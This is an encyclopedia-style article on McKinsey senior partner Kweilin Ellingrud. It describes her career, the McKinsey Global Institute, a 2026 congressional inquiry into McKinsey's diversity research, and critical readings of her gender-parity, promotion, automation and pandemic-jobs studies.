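# Kweilin Ellingrud: career and research at McKinsey

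## Education and career at McKinsey

Kweilin Ellingrud is a senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey & Company and a director of the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), the firm's business and economics research arm. She works from Minneapolis and also leads McKinsey's diversity and inclusion work worldwide. She has co-written studies of how automation and AI may affect jobs and of women's place in the economy, including the *Power of Parity* reports. She also co-wrote *The Broken Rung* (2025), a book about women's careers.

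Ellingrud became a consultant long before she became a research director, and she has continued to serve clients throughout. This matters when reading the McKinsey Global Institute's research, because the institute belongs to a firm that sells advice on many of the same subjects.

### Education and first jobs

Accounts of her education differ slightly. McKinsey's *Kweilin Ellingrud*, an older profile on the firm's Brazilian site, lists only Harvard University, with an MBA and a bachelor's degree in economics and political science. IDFA's *Kweilin Ellingrud*, a biography on the International Dairy Foods Association's site, adds that she earned the Harvard degree magna cum laude. But Bader (2025), in *A Global View*, an article for Wellesley College's magazine, puts her in Wellesley's class of 1999. According to Carlson School of Management's *Kweilin Ellingrud*, she attended both Harvard and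 Wellesley. None of these accounts gives the years she spent at each.

Ellingrud earned her MBA at Harvard Business School, where she was president of the Women's Student Association (co-president, according to the Carlson School).

Before college she went to local schools in France, China, Ecuador and Japan. She told Bader that China and Japan had shown her "two ends of the [gender equality] spectrum" and led her to think about how women live and lead in different places.

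The fullest account of Ellingrud's early jobs is EEOC's *Kweilin Ellingrud*, a biography posted with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's testimony records. She began at McKinsey as an analyst in the New York office. She then spent two years at the Center for Women & Enterprise, a Boston nonprofit that helps women start and expand businesses, where she created a program of microloans (very small business loans) for low-income women. She returned to McKinsey in 2005. Impax Asset Management's *Kweilin Ellingrud* places the nonprofit job before McKinsey, which fits only her second period at the firm.

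### Operations and life insurance

In 2012 she became the first woman to lead McKinsey's Minneapolis office, a post she held until 2016. According to her EEOC biography, which dates from that period, the office had about 70 people and her job was to develop clients, widen the firm's reach and improve retention. That biography lists her as a partner, and the most recent award it mentions is from 2015. IDFA's biography, which cites her work on COVID-19, lists her as a senior partner, so she was promoted sometime between the two.

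McKinsey consultants belong to an office and usually to one or more practices, which are groups that specialize in an industry or a type of problem. Ellingrud led the North American practice for life insurance and annuities (contracts that pay the holder a regular income, often in retirement) and helped lead the North American operations practice. *Kweilin Ellingrud*, from the packaging-industry association PMMI, also lists her as a leader of the financial services practice.

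Operations consultants study a company's operating model, meaning which teams do which work, in what order and with what systems, and try to change it so that the same output takes less time or money. McKinsey describes Ellingrud's share of this as process redesign, digital tools and analytics. A life insurer's daily work includes taking applications, judging each applicant's risk, keeping records on policies that may run for decades, and paying claims. Consultants might follow one application from the customer's first call to the signed policy, find where it waits in a queue or where two people check the same form, and then drop those steps or hand them to software.

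McKinsey's older profile of Ellingrud lists 46 titles from October 2017 to October 2024, six of them about insurance. One from 2021 is on the need for US life and annuities companies to become more productive, and one from 2019 is on what insurers could learn about new products from technology and consumer companies. In the same years, she co-wrote automation studies on a similar question (which tasks could a machine do, and what then happens to the people who did them?), but for a whole labor market instead of one insurer's back office.

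Alongside her client work, Ellingrud has served on the boards of College Possible, the YWCA of Minneapolis and the Greater Twin Cities United Way, and has advised UN Women on strategy for its HeForShe campaign. She is a member of the Council on Foreign Relations, writes a column for Forbes, and is a trustee of the Committee for Economic Development, the policy arm of The Conference Board, a business research group.

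### The McKinsey Global Institute

The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) publishes long reports on the world economy. As of late 2026, its front page features studies of weak points in global trade, the cost of adapting to climate change, energy security after the Strait of Hormuz crisis, the global balance sheet, and the US workforce (*Workforce in motion*, which Ellingrud co-wrote). Its researchers start from what is happening inside particular industries and build up to claims about whole economies, a method the institute calls "micro-to-macro". Its stated mission is to give people who run companies, governments and nonprofits a "fact base" for decisions.

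McKinsey's partners fund the McKinsey Global Institute's (MGI) research, and no business, government or other institution commissions it, according to MGI's profiles on Altiorem, a research library, and Swapcard, an events platform. According to the Swapcard profile, MGI also ranked first among private-sector think tanks in a University of Pennsylvania index four years in a row, though that category excludes universities and nonprofit institutes.

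If the funding statement is accurate, no company or ministry can pay for an MGI report and steer its result. But the institute is still not independent of McKinsey. The partners who fund the research make their living from consulting, and the directors who lead it also advise clients. According to the Carlson School, the *Power of Parity* studies, which Ellingrud worked on, led to client work with philanthropies, multilateral organizations and companies. None of this makes an MGI estimate wrong, but a firm that sells help with automation or gender equality benefits when the sums at stake look large, so readers have good reason to look closely at the assumptions behind its estimates.

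McKinsey Global Institute's *Our People* lists Shubham Singhal, a senior partner in Detroit who serves healthcare clients, at the top as chair, alongside six directors, including Ellingrud. All six directors are senior partners of the firm, and most specialize in a field, such as technology and AI for Tanguy Catlin or Asia and China for Nick Leung. The next tier is four MGI partners, each with a line of research such as climate risk or productivity, followed by eight senior fellows and experts who lead research on narrower subjects.

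The MGI Council consists of 17 McKinsey partners, from offices including São Paulo and Shenzhen, who advise on what the institute studies while running practices or offices elsewhere in the firm. Marco Piccitto, who manages the Mediterranean office, chairs it. Council members can also lead research, as Ellingrud did on gender equality and on the pandemic's effect on jobs.

### From Council member to director

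McKinsey's profiles of Ellingrud do not say when she became a director. IDFA's biography lists her on the Council and cites *COVID-19 and jobs*, which appeared in April 2020, so she had not yet become a director by then. The director title first appears in her byline on *How has COVID-19 reshaped the way Americans want to work?*, an article by Dua, Ellingrud and colleagues (2022) that the World Economic Forum republished that July. Websites sometimes update old bylines, so she may not have held the title at the time.

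Her list of publications fits an appointment around 2022. McKinsey published all 16 titles from that year under its own name. Three of them are on insurance, and the last insurance title is from March. Of the next eleven titles, starting in January 2023, seven are MGI reports.

Ellingrud continued to lead McKinsey's life insurance practice for a time after becoming a director of the McKinsey Global Institute. Impax's biography lists both roles and says she had been at the firm for 22 years. The Conference Board's *Kweilin Ellingrud* gives her title as "Director" in the heading but describes her as a Council member in the paragraph below, presumably because only one was updated. McKinsey's newest profile lists the insurance job as a past role.

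An earlier description of the institute, the Hinrich Foundation's *McKinsey Global Institute*, lists six senior partners as the institute's leaders, with Sven Smit as chair. Ellingrud is the only one of the six who is still a director. Smit is no longer chair, and Piccitto has moved to the Council.

In McKinsey Global Institute's *MGI's new chair Shubham Singhal on AI, productivity, and other key trends*, an interview from early February 2026, Singhal named five research themes: global connections, the world's resources, human potential, productivity and prosperity, and the technologies and markets of the future. Ellingrud's work falls under three of these themes. Milken Institute's *Kweilin Ellingrud* describes her as leading MGI's research on productivity in countries and companies, on work with generative AI, and on human capital, meaning what people know and can do.

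The main productivity study on her list is *Rekindling US productivity for a new era* (February 2023). Its main finding, according to McKinsey's *How the US can capture a $10 trillion opportunity by rekindling productivity*, is that a return to historical rates of productivity growth would add $10 trillion to US output. Olivia White, then also an MGI director, put the gain at roughly $15,000 per household in 2030. Across roughly 130 million households, that comes to about $2 trillion for the year, so the $10 trillion must be a total over several years. Her list also includes *The next big arenas of competition* (October 2024); "arenas" is MGI's term for industries that grow unusually fast.

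Singhal's interviewer objected that a think tank like MGI might treat more productivity as the answer to everything. Singhal replied that productivity has to come with growth for individuals as well as for countries. He argued that if workers displaced by AI do not find new jobs, consumer demand weakens, investment dries up, and the productivity gains stop. Ellingrud has written mostly about the part of MGI's work that deals with what happens to these workers.

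### The diversity role

Ellingrud also leads diversity and inclusion for McKinsey globally, according to *Kweilin Ellingrud*, the newest profile, on the firm's German careers site. Gender on the Ballot's *Kweilin Ellingrud* and the author notes to The Portobello Bookshop's *The Broken Rung* give her title as Chief Diversity Officer, a post that her co-author Lareina Yee was the first to hold.

The role also has a commercial side. McKinsey's *Diversity and Inclusion* page, which offers consulting on the subject, lists Ellingrud as one of six experts. The service consists of measuring a client's current position, setting a strategy, training people and changing how they behave.

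The post became more exposed in 2025, when President Trump ordered his government to press private firms to drop their diversity policies. McKinsey kept its policies. Bloomberg Law's *McKinsey Champions Diversity While Rivals Abandon Targets* (2025) quotes a February 3 memo to staff in which Bob Sternfels, the global managing partner, wrote that the firm would "continue to boldly pursue" both diversity and meritocracy, a combination he called "our diverse meritocracy". People Matters' *McKinsey adapts DEI strategy while competitors step away* adds, however, that McKinsey does not enforce formal quotas or targets and has adapted its language to the new rules.

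Ellingrud's profile may reflect some of that adapting. In the older version, whose publication list ends in October 2024, her subjects include racial equity, and she works with companies on "gender and racial equality". The newest version, which dates from 2025 or later because it mentions *The Broken Rung*, refers only to gender equality. The change could equally be routine editing. Her remarks to Bader in the summer of 2025 were about women's pay and careers and did not address the firm's policies.

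The pressure then moved from McKinsey's hiring to its research. On August 17, 2026, Representative Brandon Gill, who chairs a House Oversight Committee task force, asked Sternfels for the data and internal correspondence behind four McKinsey reports (House Oversight Committee, *Letter Request to McKinsey and Company re DEI Reports*, 2026). The reports, published in 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2023, link diverse management to better financial results. Gill alleges that they encouraged companies to hire by race and sex, which is illegal, and that their findings do not hold up.

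The second half of the charge is stronger than the first. As Gill notes, McKinsey has never released the datasets, so outsiders cannot rerun its analysis. The accounting researchers Jeremiah Green and John Hand instead tested the claim on companies in the S&P 500 index. The letter cites them for the claim that McKinsey probably has cause and effect reversed, and that companies diversify because they are doing well. It cites a Washington Examiner article for its separate statement that researchers cannot recreate McKinsey's results. A failure to find the link in a different set of firms would not refute the original result, but the burden of proof is on McKinsey while it withholds the data. Even if the correlation held, it would not show that diversity raises profits, and by Gill's own account McKinsey says it found only a correlation.

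A McKinsey spokesperson told HR Dive that the firm stood by its research and would continue to comply with the law, though it agreed with Gill that race and gender should not guarantee outcomes. HR Dive also mentions a report from the same month by a Berkeley professor, who found that S&P 500 companies that had cut their diversity programs did no better than those that kept them, and sometimes did worse.

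Ellingrud is not a target of the inquiry, and the letter does not name her. The McKinsey author it names is Vivian Hunt. Three of the reports date from the period covered by Ellingrud's publication list, but none of them is on it. Still, she leads the firm's diversity work, and the disputed research is the firm's best-known argument for it.

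## Research on women's economic participation

Ellingrud's own research on gender began with the *Power of Parity* series, which argued that whole economies would produce far more if women took part in paid work on the same terms as men. This was a larger claim than the one in the disputed diversity reports. The series made her known outside the firm. Twin Cities Business, a Minnesota magazine, described her as McKinsey's "preeminent voice and researcher on gender equality".

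### How Power of Parity began

Ellingrud told the business magazine Leaders in 2020 that the idea for the research came from a video of the actress Emma Watson addressing the UN about HeForShe, the campaign to involve men and boys in gender equality. She offered to help UN Women with its strategy and within days was working on it in New York. She recalled that the campaign had won allies but had not yet given male politicians and chief executives an economic reason to care. So she asked Dominic Barton, then McKinsey's managing director, for a team to measure the opportunity country by country. The McKinsey Global Institute released the result in September 2015, during the week of the UN General Assembly.

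The project therefore had an advocate's purpose before it had a result, and a small number would have been of little use to it.

Her EEOC biography says she led the work globally and in the United States, while the editors of Leaders write that she "instigated and co-led" it. The US report names her as one of five leaders of the research.

### Scoring 95 countries

The 2015 global report contains a scorecard of gender inequality and a separate estimate of lost output. The scorecard covers 95 countries and 15 indicators. Some indicators concern work, such as women's participation in the labor force and their presence in leadership jobs. Others concern society more broadly, including education, maternal mortality, political representation and violence against women. MGI graded inequality on each indicator as low, medium, high or extremely high. In 40 countries, it found high or extremely high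 inequality on at least half of the indicators.

The US edition of *The Power of Parity* (Ellingrud, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2016) grades inequality on each indicator, usually starting from a ratio of women to men. The United States had 66 women in business leadership and management for every 100 men, a ratio that counted as high or extremely high inequality. The team cut the list to ten indicators suited to a rich country, adding single motherhood and teenage pregnancy, and combined them into a score for each state's distance from parity. State scores ran from 0.58 to 0.74, all in the "high" band.

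Combining such different measures into one score takes some judgment. A state could raise its score by electing more women or by reducing teenage pregnancy, and readers could not tell which from the total.

The scorecard also does not produce the famous dollar figure. MGI connects the two by correlation. Countries where women are closer to equality at work tend to be more equal in other ways too, and MGI argues from this that the economic gains depend on social progress. WUNRN's *The Power of Parity* (2017) summarizes a follow-up report that names six services that could open up work for women: education, family planning, maternal health, financial inclusion, digital inclusion and help with unpaid care. The argument is plausible, but the correlation alone cannot show what causes what. Countries may get richer and more equal together, or women's paid work may come first and change society.

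### Calculating the missing output

MGI calculates the dollar figure from the number of working-age women, how many of them are in the labor force, how many hours they work, and which sectors they work in. The sector matters because an hour of work produces more measured output in oil refining, for example, than in a restaurant. Multiplying workers by hours and by output per hour gives women's contribution to GDP. The team then repeats the calculation with narrower gaps between women and men in labor force participation, hours, and sector.

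Here is an example with invented numbers, for a country with 100 men and 100 women of working age:

| | In work | Hours per week | Output per hour | Weekly output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80 | 40 | $50 | $160,000 |
| Women today | 60 | 30 | $40 | $72,000 |
| Women, gaps partly closed | 70 | 32 | $45 | $100,800 |
| Women, full parity | 80 | 40 | $50 | $160,000 |

Each of the three gaps is a quarter or less, but because they multiply, women produce only 45 percent of what men do. If men's output stays the same, closing the gaps partway raises the country's total output by about 12 percent, from $232,000 to $260,800, and full parity raises it by 38 percent.

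The global report's $12 trillion estimate comes from a partial scenario in which each country closes its gender gaps as fast as the fastest-improving country in its region. A country that starts far behind would still be behind at the end. Full parity would add $28 trillion. Both figures are extra output in the single year 2025, compared with what the world would have produced on existing trends.

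MGI then repeated the analysis for individual countries and regions. It started with India in November 2015 because India had the most to gain. Women produced only 17 percent of GDP there, compared with 37 percent worldwide. Ellingrud told Leaders that by 2020 the team had also covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and much of Asia and was working on Africa. The 2018 Asia Pacific report estimated that the region could gain $4.5 trillion a year by 2025.

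### The United States report

American women made up 46 percent of the labor force in 2016 but produced about 40 percent of GDP. Ellingrud and her co-authors compared three scenarios for 2025. If existing trends continued, GDP would reach $22.1 trillion in 2014 dollars. If every state narrowed its gender gaps as fast as the best state had over the previous decade, GDP would be $2.1 trillion, or 10 percent, higher. Full parity would add $4.3 trillion.

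Ellingrud and colleagues made the middle scenario more cautious by taking its benchmarks from large states, which avoided copying growth that looked fast only because it started from almost nothing. For participation among people of prime working age, the benchmark was New York. But they chose a benchmark separately for each of the three gaps, so the scenario may combine the best records of different states. A state would then have to achieve several things that no single state had managed together.

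Higher participation accounts for 38 percent of the $2.1 trillion. Another 32 percent comes from longer hours, mostly from women moving from part-time to full-time work, and the remaining 30 percent comes from a shift into more productive sectors. Every state would gain at least 5 percent, and half would gain more than 10 percent.

The United States was already a relative leader on gender parity, and Ellingrud said in New Equipment Digest's *There's a $2 Trillion GDP Boost in Shrinking the U.S. Gender Gap* (2016), "We were surprised that there was such a large economic opportunity still at stake." The opportunity is large partly because the US economy is so big that ten percent of its GDP is a very large sum.

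### Jobs, unpaid care and the word "could"

The accounting adds workers and assumes they produce something, so it does not show whether there would be jobs for all these women. The report treats jobs as a condition of its best-in-class scenario, which needs 6.4 million more of them and about $475 billion in extra capital investment in 2025, along with better child care, training and parental leave. The authors concede that companies and governments would have to examine closely what stops productive jobs from being created, but they do not show that the investment would follow.

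By the report's figures, participation accounts for about $800 billion of the gain. Spread over 6.4 million jobs, that is roughly $125,000 a job, close to the average output of an American worker at the time. This suggests that the new workers are meant to be about as productive as average, which seems generous. Many people outside paid work have been away from it for years or can only take certain hours, so they might well produce less than average at first.

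Another assumption in the full-parity scenario is that men's output stays at $13.6 trillion while women's rises from $8.4 trillion to $12.7 trillion. This requires women to enter the productive sectors without taking jobs or pay from men already there, which could happen if those sectors grew enough. If they did not, some of women's gain would be a transfer from men, which might be fair but would not add to GDP.

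When a mother takes a job and pays someone to look after her children, GDP includes both jobs, though it did not include the unpaid care she provided before. Part of any GDP gain from higher participation is therefore work that was already being done without pay. Ellingrud and colleagues acknowledge that GDP leaves out unpaid care. They estimate that American women do about twice as much of it as men, and value it at $1.5 trillion a year using minimum wages. But the $2.1 trillion GDP gain subtracts nothing for care that families would have to replace or go without, so it overstates how much better off the country would be.

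Ellingrud (2016) made a related point in *5 Myths About America's Gender Gap*, a TIME article published the same day as coverage of the US report. The article includes the subheading "No, women do not work less".

The report clearly presents the $2.1 trillion as a scenario. It calls full parity within a decade unlikely, partly because barriers will remain and partly because taking a job is a personal choice. It puts the gain at "as much as" $2.1 trillion, but New Equipment Digest reported that greater equality "would add at least" that sum, turning a maximum into a minimum. McKinsey's headlines made such misreadings easy because they emphasized the dollar figure and left out the conditions, which appeared only in the text.

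The target year has now passed. The best-in-class scenario implied growth of about 3.1 percent a year, compared with 2.3 percent on existing trends, and the US economy actually grew by roughly 2.5 percent a year between 2014 and 2024. This does not refute the estimate, because the scenario was conditional and growth depends on many other factors. For the same reasons, the estimate is hard to prove wrong, though a governor can still use it to gauge how much the gaps might cost.

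### Testimony on the technology industry

On May 18, 2016, Ellingrud testified about diversity in technology companies before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination. According to the transcript, *Meeting of May 18, 2016*, she began by saying that by 2020 there would be 1.4 million computing jobs and only 400,000 skilled workers to fill them.

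That was the weakest part of her testimony. The United States already had around four million people in computer and mathematical occupations, so the 1.4 million must have been a count of new openings. Employers fill many such openings with people who trained in other fields.

She had better evidence on women, whose share of computer science degrees had fallen from 37 percent in 1984 to 18 percent. In a 2015 survey by McKinsey and the nonprofit Lean In, women held about 37 percent of entry-level jobs at technology companies, 20 to 25 percent of middle management jobs and 15 percent of top jobs. She attributed women's underrepresentation to bias inside companies and to the loss of candidates long before they reached the point of applying for a job.

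For the second, Ellingrud drew on 2,400 interviews that McKinsey had done with Facebook. Ninety-one percent of girls knew of computer science, but only 44 percent were willing to try it. Black and Hispanic students were less likely to be aware of the subject, and three-quarters of public high schools did not offer it. Women were 2.5 times as likely as men to say that people in technology were boring or unlike them.

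Jenny Yang, who chaired the commission, pointed out that Black and Latino students made up 9 percent of graduates from top computing and engineering programs but often only about 4 percent of technical staff at leading firms. A shortage of graduates cannot explain that difference. Ellingrud recommended that companies remove bias at every level of management, and suggested using advanced analytics to detect systematic discrimination in a company or an industry. She also cited firms outside technology that tied 15 percent of senior leaders' pay to diversity targets.

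### The Broken Rung

Ellingrud returned to the question of who gets promoted in *The Broken Rung* (March 2025), which she wrote with two other McKinsey senior partners, Lareina Yee and María del Mar Martínez. The authors argue that women do better than men in education but fall behind at the first promotion to manager, the "broken rung" of the title, well before they reach any glass ceiling. According to McKinsey's *Author Talks*, the book combines a decade of research, conversations with more than 50 leaders and the authors' own careers.

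The main statistic is that companies promote 81 women, and 77 women of color, to manager for every 100 men. An earlier version of the publisher's blurb gives 87 and 73. The figures come from different years of McKinsey's survey with Lean In. Both years show a gap, but a single year's number is not very stable, since the figure for women fell while the figure for women of color rose.

The statistic compares chances of promotion. If a company promotes 10 percent of its junior men in a year, it promotes about 8 percent of its junior women. If it began with equal numbers of each, 45 percent of its new managers would be women. This is a real loss, but it is much smaller than the gap at the top of American business, where women run only 10 percent of Fortune 500 companies. Next Big Idea Club's *A Woman’s Guide to Maximizing Her Earning Potential* presents the missing first promotion as the biggest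 obstacle women face. For women's share to fall from 45 percent to 10, they must also lose considerable ground later, or have started from a much smaller share.

The ratio does not compare women and men with the same job, experience and performance ratings, so it cannot separate the effect of biased managers from that of, for example, differences in the roles women and men first take. McKinsey may well be right to attribute the gap to "systemic barriers", but that conclusion needs evidence beyond the ratio.

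### Experience capital and the pay gap

The book's explanation centers on experience capital, the knowledge and skill that people build up at work. Ellingrud cited research on corporate careers in From Day One's *How Women Can Build “Experience Capital” to Overcome Obstacles to Career Success*. She said that about half of lifetime earnings reflect education and what a person brings to a first job, and the rest reflects what the person learns afterward.

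For example, a hypothetical worker who starts at $50,000 a year and earns $4 million over 40 years would have earned $2 million if her pay had never risen. The other $2 million counts as the return on experience.

The book measures experience capital by pay, which rises for many reasons besides learning. A promotion, for example, brings a raise even if the new manager has learned nothing new. If an employer passes over a capable woman, the measure will show her with less experience capital than the man who got the job, even if they learned the same things. The book uses experience capital to explain why women fall behind, but the measure partly reflects the fact that they have fallen behind.

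Ellingrud traces about 80 percent of the gender pay gap to two differences in work experience. Women spend less time in paid work, which accounts for roughly a third, and they tend to move into lower-paying occupations. Neither is simply a choice. A woman may cut her hours because nobody else will look after a parent, or change occupation because her employer has stopped promoting her. Women could therefore not necessarily close 80 percent of the gap by choosing differently.

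### Advice to women and decisions by employers

Most of the book's advice is for the individual reader. The authors urge women to look for growing industries and for companies that develop their staff, and to treat changing jobs as normal. Ellingrud also points to jobs with responsibility for a company's financial results, since chief executives promoted from within usually come from such jobs. McKinsey's *Five actions to shrink the pay gap* (2025), an email newsletter based on the book, advises young women to negotiate their first salaries and learn to use new technology, including generative AI. It also suggests setting aside 10 percent of the workweek for learning, which will be hardest for women who already do most of the unpaid care at home.

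Much of this is probably good advice. A woman choosing between two employers is better off with the one that promotes women, and she cannot wait for the other to reform. The publisher makes this case openly in the blurb, writing that companies must do more but that "you don't have to wait."

But this kind of advice helps an individual reader more than it helps women as a group. If a company promotes women less often than equally able men, a woman who learns more will improve her own chances, but the company will still hold other women to the higher standard. According to the publisher's description of the book, men get more value from their experience than women do. If that is the cause, women's problem is partly the return on their experience, and gathering more of it means working harder for the same reward. Ellingrud told From Day One that women would catch up if they built "more and equal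 experience capital to men", but that follows only if employers reward that experience equally.

Women could still put some pressure on employers by leaving companies with poor promotion records. If enough did, those companies would lose good staff and might change, but job applicants can rarely see a company's promotion rates by sex. McKinsey also gives employers a role, citing research by Ellingrud and co-authors on "people + performance winners", companies that do well financially and also raise the lifetime earnings of both their male and female employees. In her 2016 testimony, Ellingrud went further, proposing searches for patterns of discrimination and giving the example of executives whose pay depended on diversity targets. Those measures act on the people who decide promotions, and the book says promotion is where the rung breaks.

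## Studies of automation and the pandemic's effect on jobs

Between 2019 and 2021, Ellingrud's research expanded from women's work to the whole labor market. She co-wrote a study of how automation might affect women and men by 2030, then an estimate of how many American jobs the first COVID-19 lockdowns put at risk, then a forecast of how the pandemic would change work over the following decade. All three divide the labor market into about 800 occupations, an approach MGI developed for earlier work on automation.

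### How MGI estimates the effect of automation

Ellingrud did not design the method. It dates from two MGI reports of 2017, and she is not among the authors of either.

Machines usually take over some of a worker's tasks and leave the rest. So Manyika, Chui and colleagues (2017), in *A future that works*, split occupations into about 2,000 activities. Kane (2017), in a slide presentation of the same title on the same research, gives the example of a retail salesperson, whose activities include greeting customers. Each activity requires certain capabilities, which may be physical, like dexterity and moving around a room, or social, like sensing what another person feels.

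The researchers judged how well existing technology could supply each capability and used those judgments to determine which activities a machine could perform. They then added up the hours people spend on those activities to estimate the automation potential, the share of current work hours that existing technology could in principle perform. In 2017 they estimated this share at about half of all work hours worldwide, though they thought machines could take over fewer than 5 percent of occupations entirely.

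The second step estimates automation adoption, the share of the potential that employers put to use by a given date. Adoption lags behind the potential because someone has to build a product around the technology, the product has to cost less than the workers it replaces, and even then firms buy it gradually. In *Jobs lost, jobs gained*, Manyika, Lund and colleagues (2017) expected automation to take over about 15 percent of the world's work hours by 2030, with a range from almost nothing to 30 percent.

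MGI also projected how many additional workers employers would need, counted as full-time equivalents. People with higher incomes buy more goods and services, older populations need more nurses and carers, and investment in buildings and infrastructure creates construction work. For each occupation, MGI subtracts the jobs lost to automation from these gains. If an occupation shrinks overall, MGI counts the net loss as occupational transitions, which are moves by workers from one occupation to another. A cashier who takes the same job at a different supermarket has not made a transition.

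In an invented example, a country has 1,000 cashiers, and machines could do half of their work. If employers adopt 40 percent of that potential by 2030, automation removes a fifth of the hours, or 200 jobs. If growth in shopping adds 50 jobs, 850 remain, and MGI would count 150 transitions. If employers adopted only 10 percent of the potential, there would be no transitions, because the 50 new jobs would cover the 50 lost ones. The estimate can therefore depend more on the assumed speed of adoption than on what the researchers learn about the technology.

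The count is also a poor guide to how many people will have to retrain. Some of those 150 cashiers would have retired or left for other jobs anyway, and a store can shrink its staff by not replacing them. But the method nets losses against gains within an occupation, so it misses a cashier who loses a job in one town while a store in another town hires someone new. The researchers also took their activity data from the United States, and a shop assistant in Mumbai may spend the day quite differently from one in Minneapolis.

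Ellingrud's American reports of 2023 and 2026 use the same basic approach.

### The future of women at work

*The future of women at work*, which MGI released on June 4, 2019, at a conference held by the advocacy group Women Deliver in Vancouver, lists Ellingrud fourth among its nine authors. The lead author was Anu Madgavkar, who had worked with her on the US edition of *The Power of Parity*. The new report focused on whether women could keep up as work itself changed, whereas the earlier ones had focused on how much more women could produce if they had the same work as men.

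The report covers six rich countries (Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and four emerging economies (China, India, Mexico and South Africa). Women Deliver's *New McKinsey Global Institute Report* (2019) describes it as a look at automation "through a gender lens". The main estimate is that 40 million to 160 million women may need to change occupation by 2030, or 7 to 24 percent of working women, compared with 8 to 28 percent of men.

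These ranges are wide and overlap almost entirely. The report projected that automation would displace about 20 percent of women's jobs and 21 percent of men's, and that new demand would add 20 percent for women and 19 percent for men. These totals offer little evidence that automation would affect one sex much more than the other.

Automation threatens different jobs for women and men. Women in rich countries hold most clerical jobs, such as secretary and bookkeeper, and software can do much of that work. Men hold more of the machine-operating jobs, which are threatened by robots and other equipment. Women start with an advantage because many already work in healthcare, where the authors expected demand to grow fastest.

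That advantage depends on the assumption that women's share of each occupation stays roughly the same, so that a forecast of more nursing jobs is automatically a forecast of more jobs for women. The assumption is reasonable for a projection of ten years or so, because the makeup of occupations changes slowly. But it means that the report's comparison of men and women is a comparison of the occupations they were already in. For example, a displaced male machinist who trains as a nurse would take one of the jobs that the model assigns to women.

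The transition count includes all women who might have to make a transition, whether or not they would succeed. According to the study, they face three barriers. The first is skills. Women have less time to retrain because they do far more unpaid care, an estimated 1.1 trillion hours a year worldwide, compared with less than 400 billion for men. The second is mobility. Care at home also makes it harder to commute or to move to a city with better jobs, and in some places travel is unsafe for women. The third is access to technology. Men were 33 percent more likely than women to have internet access, and women made up only about 35 percent of students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics in higher education.

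Of these, care seems the most important, because it limits both retraining and mobility. A woman who spends every evening caring for others has no time to take even a free online course.

The forecast runs to 2030, and no statistical agency counts occupational transitions as MGI defines them, so nobody can yet check whether it is right. In the United States, secretarial jobs have continued to disappear and healthcare has been among the largest sources of new jobs, broadly as the 2019 report predicted. But the report's ratings of what machines could do predate generative AI, which can write, summarize and answer customers' questions. These tasks are common in clerical work, so the report probably understates the pressure on the office jobs that many women hold.

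### Lives and livelihoods

Less than a year later, the pandemic shut down much of the American economy. In the week ending March 28, 2020, 6.6 million people filed new claims for unemployment insurance; the record before that month was 692,000, set in 1982. McKinsey's *Lives and livelihoods* appeared within days. Ellingrud was listed second among its five authors, after Susan Lund, who had worked on *Jobs lost, jobs gained*.

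The authors kept the list of 800 occupations but replaced the questions about technology with questions about whether governments typically treated an occupation as essential and whether it required people to be close to one another. Bartenders and nurses both work close to other people, for example, but only nurses are considered essential. The authors then adjusted for shifts in spending between industries, such as from restaurants to grocery stores.

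They concluded that a nationwide shutdown would leave 44 million to 57 million jobs "vulnerable", up to a third of the workforce. The net figure was 42 million to 54 million, because grocers, pharmacies and delivery companies were expected to hire two to three million workers.

The term "vulnerable" included permanent job losses, temporary furloughs, shorter hours and lower pay. According to the article, the total was not a forecast of unemployment. A waiter whose restaurant closed for good and an office cleaner who lost one shift a week would each count as one vulnerable job.

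Accommodation, food services and retail accounted for 42 percent of the jobs at risk, including those of 3.9 million retail salespeople and 3.3 million cashiers. White-collar industries such as finance and professional services accounted for only 5 percent. Almost 40 percent of the vulnerable private-sector jobs were in firms with fewer than 100 people, which had little money to keep paying idle staff. The estimate left out 16 million self-employed workers for lack of data.

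Up to 86 percent of the vulnerable jobs paid less than $40,000 a year. This is the article's most important finding, because it showed that the people most likely to lose income were those with the least savings. A weaker statistic in the article is that 98 percent of these jobs paid less than a "national living wage" of $68,808 a year for a family of four. It compares one worker's pay with what two are supposed to earn, which makes almost any ordinary job look inadequate. The $68,808 matches a living-wage calculation by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a family with two working adults, each of whom would need to earn only about $34,400.

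### What happened to American jobs in 2020

Employers cut about 22 million jobs, or roughly one in seven, between February and April 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This was the worst fall on record, but it was half of McKinsey's lower figure. *How the coronavirus recession puts service workers at risk* (Tomaskovic-Devey, Hoyt and colleagues, 2020) had cited early estimates of 14 million to 37 million lost jobs, a range that included the actual loss.

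But those were estimates of jobs lost, while McKinsey was counting jobs at risk, so a fairer test also includes people whose hours fell. The number of Americans working part time because they could not get more hours rose by about 6.5 million over the same two months, which brings the total to around 28 million. Including people on paid leave or reduced salaries would raise it further, though perhaps not by much. *The Short-Term Economic Consequences of COVID-19* (Béland, Brodeur and Wright, 2020) found in early data that the outbreak raised unemployment and reduced hours but had no significant effect on wages.

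So the estimate was probably too high even on its own broad definition, perhaps partly because Congress acted. The article called for loans that would let small firms keep their staff, and the government lent hundreds of billions of dollars that employers didn't have to repay if they did so. Some jobs that were vulnerable in April survived because of that money, which also means that almost no outcome could have shown the estimate to be wrong.

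McKinsey was more accurate about which industries would lose jobs. Hotels, restaurants and retailers accounted for roughly 40 percent of the jobs lost by April, almost exactly their share of the vulnerable jobs. The main exception was healthcare. The article described hospitals calling retired staff back to work, but healthcare employers cut about 1.4 million jobs in April, many of them in dentists' and doctors' offices, because patients put off routine visits.

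McKinsey's predictions for individual states were less reliable. It expected states that depend on tourism, including Nevada, Hawaii, Montana and Wyoming, to lose the largest shares of their jobs. Nevada's unemployment rate reached about 30 percent, the highest in the country, and Hawaii's passed 20 percent. But Montana and Wyoming stayed below the national rate, while Michigan, where the car plants closed, was among the worst hit. McKinsey could not tell from a list of essential occupations how strict each state's restrictions would be or whether a factory would shut.

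At the end of April, Ellingrud and three of her co-authors published a follow-up, *COVID-19 and jobs*, which kept the upper figure of 57 million. Meyer and Murray (2020), in *McKinsey has some chilling data on unemployment*, noted that this was about twice the number of people who had applied for unemployment insurance by then. Citing the follow-up, they also reported that job postings had fallen 16 percent since February. According to Consulting.us' *McKinsey* (2020), unemployment claims had reached 33 million by May 11.

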